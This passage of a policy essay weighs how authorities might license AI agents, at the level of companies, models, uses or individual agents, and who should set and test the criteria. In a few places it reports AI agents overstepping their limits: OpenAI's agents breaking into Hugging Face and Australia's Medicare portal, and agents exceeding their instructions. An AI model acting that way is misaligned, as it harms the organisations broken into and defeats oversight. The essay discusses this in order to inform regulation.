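None of them can approve or stop a trial. The policy office and the licensing division still decide whether one begins, and the policy office decides whether it moves to the next phase. An evaluator who found a dangerous fault would have to persuade the policy office to act on it.

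## What public authorities can license: the company, the model or the agent

Each of Utah's agreements covers one company and one task, so officials know what they are approving. A licence for AI agents in general would need a rule about what the authority is licensing. For the agent that booked the trip to Lisbon, the authority could license the company that offers the service, the model inside the agent, the use of AI for booking and paying, or the particular agent that works for one traveller. Governments have tried or proposed versions of all four. The choice affects what officials check and which agents fall outside the rules.

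### The company

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates finance in Britain, licenses companies for particular activities. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a company commits a criminal offence if, for example, it gives investment advice when it is neither authorised nor exempt. Before authorising a company, the FCA examines its finances, its business model and the people who run it.

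The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms planning to offer AI agents. A company may need authorisation once its agent does more than give information and starts to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, as Stan reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require it. The need for authorisation depends on what the agent does, so calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt a company.

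A travel agent that only lists flights is probably outside these rules. If it pays from the traveller's bank account, the company behind it may be providing a payment service. If it finds her a loan for the fare, the company may be acting as a credit broker.

A bank that buys an agent from another company remains responsible for it. The FCA expects the bank to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and how staff would control it in real time, including in a crisis. This is close to what Reed and colleagues recommend, and it gives customers an identifiable company to complain to. But the FCA authorises the bank and doesn't examine the agent, which doesn't have to pass a test like the ones that Feng and colleagues or Bressman and colleagues propose.

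The FCA published its expectations on the day Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in the UK. Meta says Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and make purchases, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*. The FCA named no company, but two other regulators dealt with Muse directly. Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the Competition and Markets Authority, and it agreed to report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, as the product develops. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes this reporting as voluntary.

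These three regulators work with Ofcom, the communications regulator, in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In a joint statement in the autumn, the four said that organisations remain responsible under existing law for the agents they deploy, as Poultney reports in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (2026). On 16 November they wrote to ministers, saying that companies should approach regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later changes against those requirements.

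Updates are a particular problem when the licence belongs to a company, because they can turn an unregulated product into a regulated one. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending and later begins to recommend credit cards. It suggests a fresh legal assessment whenever an update gives an agent new data, lets it take a new kind of action or reduces human oversight. A retailer that lets another company's agent check the status of orders might want to approve any update that lets the agent request refunds. The retailer could write that into the contract if it had enough bargaining power to get the supplier to agree.

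Data access can also affect people who never chose to use the agent. For example, an agent that reads its user's inbox also reads messages from everyone who has written to her. The Information Commissioner's Office plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026).

The larger gap is unregulated advice. An AI tool that gives general information about pensions, without a personal recommendation, is outside the FCA's remit. Mills found that about 26 percent of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Only 40 percent realise they have no formal way to seek compensation if they act on such advice and lose money, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Mills's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt" the boundary of regulation.

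The FCA isn't asking for that yet. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that it would first make full use of its existing powers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Rathi thought the boundary might eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament. Mills also judged the existing framework sound, and notes that those he consulted did not want to replace it. This is somewhat reassuring, although many of them were companies that already know how to work within it.

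The framework has also rarely been applied to agents that act alone. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Mills warns that as firms come to rely on the same few models, they may all make the same mistake at once. An authority that examines one company at a time could find no fault with any of them and still miss this risk.

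### The model

One model can run inside thousands of agents, so an authority that licensed models would have far fewer decisions to make than one that licensed agents. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress did not adopt either idea.

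The United States has since relied on voluntary testing and disclosure. The White House order of June 2026 set up reviews that developers can decline. Bergman criticised the order for covering models and not clinics. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

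These laws help officials find out about dangers and let a state penalise a developer that breaks the rules. None of them creates a licence, because a developer doesn't need a state's permission to release a model, and no official has to decide beforehand whether it is safe enough.

The state laws also focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An agent that sent thousands of travellers to the wrong city would fall far below both thresholds.

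China goes further. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this works much like permission to launch. But the rules deal mainly with the content a service produces, and an agent can make mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, without producing any forbidden content.

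A bank would learn little about a particular agent from even a strict model licence, because the same model can work with a locked payment tool in one product and an unlocked one in another. A licence that applied only at release would also not cover what unreleased models do inside the developer, as in the Hugging Face break-in. To cover such cases, an authority would have to license training or internal use. SB 53 takes a small step towards this by requiring large developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

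### The use

The European Union's AI Act bases many of its strictest requirements on what people use an AI system for. A system that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan is "high-risk", whichever model it runs on, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include booking a trip.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself and then declares that the system complies. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines.

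The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, and it allows the amount of oversight to vary with the risk and the system's autonomy, so an agent at level 4, or perhaps even level 5, could comply. But even if a provider supplied all these controls, the overseers could still approve whatever they see, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did.

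Rules based on use are hard to apply to general agents, because the user often decides what the agent is for. The Act can therefore shift responsibility to the user. If an employer uses an assistant designed for office work to rank job applicants, the employer can legally become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. This closes a loophole, but a small employer may not realise that it has become responsible for a conformity assessment by giving its assistant a single instruction.

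These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027. Until then, businesses can use agents to screen job applicants without anyone having to complete the assessment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the duties will start on 2 August 2028.

Singapore published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, name the people responsible for it, and decide which actions a person must approve first, such as irreversible ones. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation judges its own agents, much as ExxonMobil does.

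### The individual agent

An authority could also list or license each agent that acts for someone. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, by the law professor Goodman (2026), describes it as the first draft federal law on the power of AI agents. The act would cover "custodial user agents", software that has a person's express, limited and revocable permission to deal with a large online platform on her behalf.

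Warner mainly wants to prevent large platforms from controlling which agents people can use. A platform with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to give other companies' agents access on fair terms. For example, an Amazon customer could send her own agent to shop there. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, it would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's.

The company providing an agent would have to register it with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could represent anyone. The agent would have to protect the user's data, keep a record of its actions that the user could see, and get the user's permission before passing its authority to another agent. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, for example by booking them a worse hotel because that hotel paid the agent's maker a commission.

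Independent certifiers recognised by the commission could check whether an agent fulfilled these duties. Certification would be optional, but in a legal action against the provider, the court would presume that a certified agent had complied unless the other side proved otherwise.

The draft deals more with loyalty than with competence. An agent could put the traveller's interests first, keep perfect records and still misread the date of her flight. Goodman also points out that checking loyalty is a very hard technical problem, and that even well-meaning providers may not fully control what their agents do. Warner released the draft for discussion, so it has no legal force.

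Estonia has concentrated on identity. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that the country would be the first to give AI agents personal identification codes. With the codes, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), people would no longer have to give an assistant access to everything they can do online. They could let it only view data, draw up a payment without sending it, or spend up to a set amount.

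The government later dropped the idea of giving agents the same kind of code as people. Anni Lehari, who leads the state project on agents, feared that it would damage trust in the personal code, on which Estonia's digital services depend. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, she said the person would remain responsible even if an agent obtained a building permit, for example, on its own.

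Under the bill that followed, a person could register an extra "agent code" to show online services that software is acting for them. A central database would record who each agent belongs to. At first, registration would be limited to private individuals, with one agent each. It would be voluntary and would not include any test of the agent.

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said in ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also has a secure way to prove its identity and sign documents. Estonians do this with an ID card or phone and a PIN. If someone gave all her powers to an agent with weaker protection, an attacker could use the agent to bypass the card's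 protection. Ansper also objected that the government had written the law before designing the technology.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the legal and technical work was happening at the same time, and that slow changes to the law often hold back innovation. She said that if the technology proved too difficult or expensive, the state could abandon the plan and lose little, because the code is voluntary.

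She is probably right that an unused code would do little harm, but that doesn't address Ansper's concern about what happens if people do use it. Making the code voluntary also weakens it. ERR News describes a man who uses Claude to deal with the Estonian tax board and manage his bank accounts, stepping in only occasionally to enter a security code. Unless he chose to register the agent, the tax board would still have no easy way to tell it from him.

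According to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), no ministry had approved the bill by the comment deadline, but the cabinet approved it on 12 November. The bill still needed parliament's approval to become law.

### Could every agent need a licence?

If a legislature went further than any of these schemes and required a licence for every agent, as it does for every driver, it would first have trouble counting them, because one agent can have many versions. A travel company might offer its agent with two models, ten combinations of tools and five sets of instructions, which makes 100 versions. If the company updated each of them monthly, the licensing body would have 1,200 to assess in a year from one applicant. Users can also change an agent's instructions themselves. A licence would be useless to them if it lapsed with every change, but letting it survive every change would soon leave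 it covering an agent that nobody had tested.

Some people would ignore the licensing requirement. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, give it tools and run it privately. Its developer can't recall the copies, and a government that withdrew the model's licence would have no practical way to switch them off. The people who most need supervision, such as fraudsters, are the least likely to apply for a licence. Honest people who run agents at home would have to pay for an assessment or break the law.

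The cost would also be harder for small companies to bear. If an assessment cost £200,000, a company with a million users could recover it by charging each user 20p, while one with 2,000 users would have to charge £100. Critics of Altman's proposal in 2023 feared that licences would protect the leading AI companies from new competitors. Mills's work on finance gives some reason to take this fear seriously. He thinks AI could help small firms enter the market but could also leave them dependent on a few powerful suppliers.

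An authority could exempt small companies, as the American state laws do by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exemption makes sense for rules about the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build, but less sense for agents that handle money or medicine, because a company with ten employees can offer such an agent to thousands of people.

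Britain has other ways to lower the cost. A small company can do some regulated business as the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm, which accepts responsibility for that business. The FCA also runs an AI Lab where companies can test products. Applications to the lab and its testing environment rose by about 50 percent in a year, according to Legal 500, and several came from companies piloting payments by agents. A public body that supplied realistic test cases in the same way could save each small developer the expense of building its own.

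### Licensing only what matters most

These objections are much weaker if the law requires a licence only for certain activities, such as moving other people's money, prescribing drugs or hiring staff, than if it requires one for every agent. An agent that sorts holiday photographs or lists flights would not need a licence. The FCA's approach to companies already works this way, and so would the clinical licences that Bergman and Bressman propose.

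Consumers seem to see a similar difference between advice and action. In one survey that the British digital regulators cite, 66 percent trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 percent trusted it to place an order, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). This suggests that a rule based on what an agent can do would make sense to consumers, though a question about trust doesn't show that they want shopping agents licensed.

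The list of activities would need regular review, because individually harmless permissions can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read email and fill in web forms may be able to reset its user's bank password, although neither permission is for banking. Legal 500's three triggers for a fresh assessment would help, since someone would review all the agent's permissions whenever it gained a new data source or kind of action.

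A licence for particular activities is also easier to enforce, because most of them depend on someone else's cooperation. An agent can't move money unless a bank or payment company carries out the instruction, and it can't supply a prescription drug without a pharmacy. A pharmacist could check a public list before filling a prescription from an AI, as they might check a doctor's licence. This works even for an open-weight model running on someone's home computer, because the authority doesn't have to find the computer if the bank refuses the payment.

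Britain's FCA has begun asking financial firms to work out how they would know they are dealing with an agent, what its user has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. Mills thinks two kinds of identity are necessary, one for the person who grants the authority and one for the agent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Britain doesn't yet define an agent's identity, and that Mills fears companies will develop incompatible standards. He also wants people to be able to give agents clearly limited authority and to withdraw it. The FCA plans to develop a framework for this with industry, other regulators and AI companies.

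For the trip to Lisbon, the traveller could tell her bank that the agent may spend up to £600, only with airlines and hotels, and only until Friday. The bank would refuse a payment of £700, or one to a jeweller, whatever led the agent to request it and even if nobody had tested the agent. This would cap her loss at £600, but the agent could still spend that money on a hotel in the wrong city. Only a test of the agent itself would show how often it makes that kind of mistake, and a licence would make such losses less likely.

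A bank can apply special rules to agents only if it recognises them. If a customer gives an agent her password, its instructions may look like hers. Banks could look for signs of automation, but they would sometimes block a real customer, perhaps one who uses software because of a disability. Making it more attractive to declare an agent than to share a password would help. For example, if a bank offered quick refunds for mistakes by licensed agents, customers would have a reason to use one and declare it.

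The companies that enforce a licence may also have their own reasons to keep agents out. A large shop that makes its own shopping agent could reject a rival's and cite safety as the reason. Warner's draft tries to prevent this by requiring large platforms to admit outside agents on fair terms. A public licence could support that rule, because a platform would find it harder to claim that an agent was unsafe after an independent authority had tested it for the same task. The platform would still need the power to block a licensed agent that misbehaved, and someone would have to judge whether the platform's reasons were genuine.

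Banks and pharmacies can't stop an agent that doesn't need their cooperation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal without making a request that either organisation could refuse. To prevent such break-ins, an authority has to regulate the companies that build and test the most capable models, including models they never plan to sell.

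## Who writes the criteria and who marks the test

A law that requires a licence for moving money or prescribing drugs does not by itself settle what an agent must do to get one. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, turn that decision into measurable criteria, run the test, and grant or refuse permission. Britain divides these four jobs for self-driving cars. Parliament approves the safety principles, officials develop the criteria and assess the vehicles, and the transport secretary authorises them. OpenAI does all four jobs itself when it decides whether to release a model.

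An example shows why the division matters. Suppose a government agency wants an AI agent to decide claims for a £200 hardship payment without a caseworker approving each one. The agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 90,000 are valid. A developer offers two versions of the agent.

| Mistakes in a year | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 900 | 2,700 |
| Invalid claims paid | 2,000 | 200 |
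| Total | 2,900 | 2,900 |

Versions A and B are both right 97.1 percent of the time, and both misdirect £580,000. Most of version A's £580,000 is taxpayers' money paid to people who don't qualify, while most of version B's is money that people in hardship should have received.

### How much risk is acceptable

An engineer can show the agency that it has a choice between the two versions and estimate the cost of a third that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. But if the agency asks only for 97 percent accuracy, the first two both pass, and the developer chooses between them. Fisher and colleagues, who are computer scientists, leave what makes a decision "good" outside their work on certification and point to psychologists and philosophers. A philosopher can test whether refusing someone in need is worse than paying someone who isn't, but has no authority to impose the answer on claimants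 or taxpayers.

People don't agree on how to weigh a wrongly refused claim against a wrongly paid one. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that bodies that answer to voters should make such choices. They contrast AI with the exploding steam boilers of the 1830s, for which a private body, the Franklin Institute, could write the safety standard because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode on riverboats.

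Voters and officials have biases too. Newspapers can name a fraudster who received money, but an eligible person who gave up after a refusal may never be noticed. A minister or regulator who fears bad press would therefore lean towards version B. Caseworkers see how refusals affect people, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

Citizens' juries can give a more considered view because a small group of the public hears evidence before deciding. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two such juries in England. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. There were few jurors, so the result is only suggestive, but it is evidence against setting one acceptable level of risk for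 every kind of agent.

### Turning the decision into criteria

Criteria can be concrete. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which developers of public generative AI services must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The hardship agent needs a similar pair of limits, one on how many valid claims it refuses and one on how many invalid claims it pays.

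Those two limits would still leave out a good deal. Each group below would probably add something that the others would overlook.

| Who | Criterion | Why others might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | If the payment system fails halfway, the agent neither pays twice nor loses the claim | The fault never appears in a normal transaction |
| Caseworkers | A claim with missing papers goes to a person if the claimant has just fled their home | In the file, it looks like carelessness or fraud |
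| Lawyers | Every refusal rests on a rule in the legislation and gives a reason the claimant can challenge | A correct calculation can still be unlawful |
| Psychologists | Staff who review the agent's doubtful cases catch most of the mistakes that testers plant | On paper, a person has checked the case |
| Ethicists | No claimant loses a second payment while the first refusal is under appeal | Average losses hide repeated harm to one person |
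| Social scientists | Eligible people with irregular earnings don't stop applying | People who give up leave no record |
| Regulators | An outsider can replay any decision with the version that made it | The agency itself rarely needs to |
| Claimants | The money arrives before the rent is due | A slow payment still counts as correct |

Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates the lawyers' criterion. Between 2015 and 2019, the government estimated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights, although their entitlement depended on what they earned in each one. A test of the software's arithmetic would have found no errors, even when the resulting debt had no legal basis.

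Each group could also distort the criteria. Engineers may favour whatever the logs already record, and regulators may want the same measures for every agent because that makes agents easier to compare. Lawyers could require warnings so long that few people read them. Academics may prefer measures published in their own field. Caseworkers could define good service in a way that only a caseworker can meet, and claimants' groups might demand a human decision on every refusal, even if that delayed payments for everyone.

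### Running the test and granting permission

Engineers can build the simulated claims and repeat the test thousands of times, but a developer's own engineers know which cases their agent handles badly and could leave them out. Caseworkers can mark ambiguous claims before they see the agent's decision. They might mark the agent harshly because they see it as a rival, so the tester could mix in claims that people decided, without saying which ones. Psychologists can design the planted mistakes, and lawyers can check whether the refusals would survive an appeal. Claimants can supply the hurried, badly worded applications that a developer would be unlikely to invent.

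Researchers from outside the industry are often good at finding new kinds of failure. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports ten substantial vulnerabilities in AI agents after a two-week investigation, and calls for legal scholars, policymakers and researchers in other disciplines to study who is responsible. Such an investigation shows that a fault exists, but a licensing body also needs to know how often it will occur. A regulator can help by keeping test data secret. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Regulators may be tempted to keep using an old test, because changing it makes results hard to compare from year to year.

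The final decision should come from an authority that has to publish its reasons and that a court can overrule. The benefits agency is a poor choice because it would save on staff if the agent passed. Engineers and researchers can tell the authority how far to trust the results. The profession should be consulted too. Utah officials missed safety concerns when they launched a prescribing trial without consulting the medical board. But a veto would let the profession keep out a competitor. Public hearings can bring in people the agent would affect. They can also lead a minister to withdraw an agent over one shocking case, even if the staff who replace it make more mistakes.

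### What standards bodies can settle

NIST's centre for AI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because an executive order had required officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The changes reflect a dispute about which of the four jobs the centre should do. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, complained that the previous administration had turned NIST into a "safety model evaluation agency". He said NIST should write standards and leave industry to run the evaluations (FedScoop, *Kratsios*). The centre has kept testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had completed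 more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's work on agents is mainly about criteria. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises support for industry-led standards and open protocols, along with research on agents' security and identity. A draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to run automated tests. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that evaluators should define what they want to measure, then report details such as how much reasoning effort the model used. They can hide unique strings of text in the test questions to find out later whether a model was trained on them. They should also set a budget, for example 500,000 weighted tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so that one agent can't beat another just by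 using more computing power.

With rules like these, two laboratories testing the hardship agent should get similar results. But the rules don't limit how many valid claims it may refuse, and the centre can't refuse permission. In October, the centre and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a set of voluntary practices for when agents exceed their instructions. They include using independent auditors, but a company's own leaders decide when it is safe to start or resume work, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

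The agents initiative also has a commercial purpose, since NIST wants it to help in "cementing U.S. dominance" in AI. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told institutions that they might shape the standards by engaging early, before the standards affect procurement and supervision. That is sensible advice for a bank, but a charity for benefit claimants is less likely to have a law firm tracking the deadlines.

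International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE have a similar imbalance. Industry experts write ISO's standards, and large companies can pay staff to take part full time. The standards can also be expensive to read. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's 14 AI standards, on condition that they didn't share them. Europe's top court ruled in 2024 that standards cited in EU law must be free to read.

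Hadfield and Clark think wider membership wouldn't solve the main problem, because some of the questions aren't technical. For example, an ISO report on bias offers statistical measures, but a court deciding a discrimination case also considers intent, justification and earlier judgments. The standards may also fit agents poorly. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty, and that regulators never use many of them. A standards body is well suited to criteria that nobody disputes, such as "never pay the same claim twice".

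### Private verifiers under public supervision

Hadfield and Clark first proposed licensing private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works at Anthropic, a company these regulators would oversee. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve those outcomes. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch. The government would audit the results and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that fell short.

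The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, since all of them would have to meet the same public goals. Hadfield and Clark expect this to attract investment and engineers that a government could not. Officials might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. One regulator could also hold licences from several countries, each with its own goals, so a company would not need a separate test for every market.

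The scheme should work best when failures are common enough to count. An official could audit a random sample of the hardship agent's decisions and soon learn whether its verifier had tolerated too many wrong refusals. Rare disasters are much harder to check this way. Hadfield and Clark's own detailed example is a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody can wait for an attack to find out whether the test worked. They would have an expert group judge whether each verifier's methods justify "high confidence", so the government would still need much of the expertise it hoped to buy.

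They also admit that some fields may have too few AI companies to support competing regulators, and that regulators might help their customers cheat. They think the model can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

American states have begun to adopt parts of the idea. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organizations". A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". A California Assembly committee described the verifiers as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. An earlier version of SB 813, summarised in a California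 Legislature analysis, would have created a state commission to choose them.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it. Virginia is only studying the idea. In the version Fathom (2026) describes there, companies choose whether to have their products verified, and those that pass get a seal of approval and evidence they can use if someone sues them. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in May. If verification is voluntary, the developer of a bad agent can choose not to apply. Hadfield and Clark would instead require companies to buy the service.

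The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke their licences. According to Fathom, it would hold the verifiers and the AI companies to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. That standard would do little to help someone whose hardship claim an agent had wrongly refused.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 can expose a developer that ignores its own rules. But if the auditor checks the developer only against its own safety framework, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. It also doesn't need the auditor's permission to release a model.

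### When the tested party pays the tester

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some plants to a different system. For these plants, the researchers chose each auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

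Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show which mattered most.

The Gujarat reform is awkward for regulatory markets because it took away companies' freedom to choose their auditor, which Hadfield and Clark rely on to create competition. A government could keep some of the competition by licensing several verifiers, assigning them to developers at random, and giving more work to those whose results held up when officials repeated part of the test. Developers could still pay for all of this through a common fund.

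The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when testers work for the company whose product they are testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the 2020 report of an investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but the company didn't tell the FAA.

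The committee also cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39 percent of those who answered reported possible undue pressure. Hadfield and Clark put much of the blame on the government for leaving the FAA's oversight badly underfunded despite repeated warnings from inspectors. They make a similar point about the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes. Both cases suggest that delegating a test saves less public money than it seems to, because officials still need staff to check the tester. A psychologist could also have challenged the four-second assumption about human behaviour, and might likewise challenge a licence that relies on a caseworker to catch the agent's mistakes.

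### Professions, and a board designed to resist them

Keeping companies out of the decision can give too much power to the people whose work the agent would replace. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered other businesses to stop whitening teeth, after dentists had complained mainly about those businesses' low prices. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board wasn't immune from competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

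Strict licensing doesn't always improve the service. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from different states. They found that stricter dental licensing raised prices but didn't produce healthier teeth. The study compared stricter with looser licensing, so it doesn't show that patients would be safe with none. But it suggests that a licensing body should have to show what each requirement achieves.

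The Cicero Institute's model bill on clinical AI, the *AI Medical Services Act*, responds to this concern. It would create an 11-member licensing board with only one seat reserved for a doctor. The other ten members would be a nurse, a pharmacist, a psychologist, a hospital representative, an ethicist, a member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as AI or health technology. The governor could remove any member at any time without giving a reason.

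Any rule that materially restricted what AI may do, or made it harder to enter the market, would need a two-thirds vote of the board. The board would also have to set out substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that it had chosen the least restrictive remedy. Two-thirds of the board's 11 members is eight votes, so any four members could block a restriction. Ordinary decisions would need only a majority of those present, and six members make a quorum, so four votes could be enough to relax a rule.

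The board would also have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 with an ethics review. If it missed that deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence once it swore that it met the minimum requirements. The licence would last up to 90 days while the board decided. A small new board with a rush of applications could therefore license agents it had never assessed, though the Cicero Institute is right that delay also harms patients who can't find a doctor.

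The evidence from dentistry supports the institute's worry about professions, but the voting rule replaces a bias against new entrants with a bias in their favour. The rule is especially risky when harms are rare, because the board might need evidence from thousands of patients to justify a restriction. A fairer rule would require the same majority and written evidence to loosen a limit as to tighten it.

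### Should anyone be able to grant full autonomy?

The Cicero bill would let its board license AI that diagnoses and treats patients without supervision, even in critical cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, but they define autonomy differently, by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom of their scale, the model has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, it chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond limits people have set.

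By this definition, the hardship agent isn't fully autonomous if it can only read claims and use a locked payment tool, even when no caseworker approves its decisions. The same agent is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A ban on "full autonomy" would have to specify which definition it uses.

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face reviewed research and product marketing and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They conclude that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control, as do some benefits, such as efficiency and help for disabled users. They worry most about agents that can write new code, because developers can no longer block every dangerous action in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

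The paper's strongest point is about agents that can escape their limits, and the break-in at Hugging Face a year later supports it. The case for keeping a person in every decision is weaker, because the review lists possible harms without measuring how often they happen or comparing them with the mistakes people make. In 1980, the staff could consult separate warning systems, but a caseworker who sees only the agent's summary of a claim has nothing to check it against.

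Supporters of full autonomy say it could help scientists understand human intelligence, offset human error, or lead to a general AI that solves problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a general AI. This doesn't fully answer Emanuel and colleagues' argument that a doctor can worsen the results of an AI that performs better than the doctor. One answer is to let people stop the agent and change its rules without having to approve each decision.

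*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) objects more narrowly to fully autonomous agents in complex settings "at this stage of development", and proposes first building systems in which people and agents work together. Better evidence could change that conclusion, whereas Mitchell and colleagues would keep some human control permanently. Feng and colleagues cite the case against full autonomy, but their certificates could limit an agent to a lower level of autonomy without banning a whole kind of agent.

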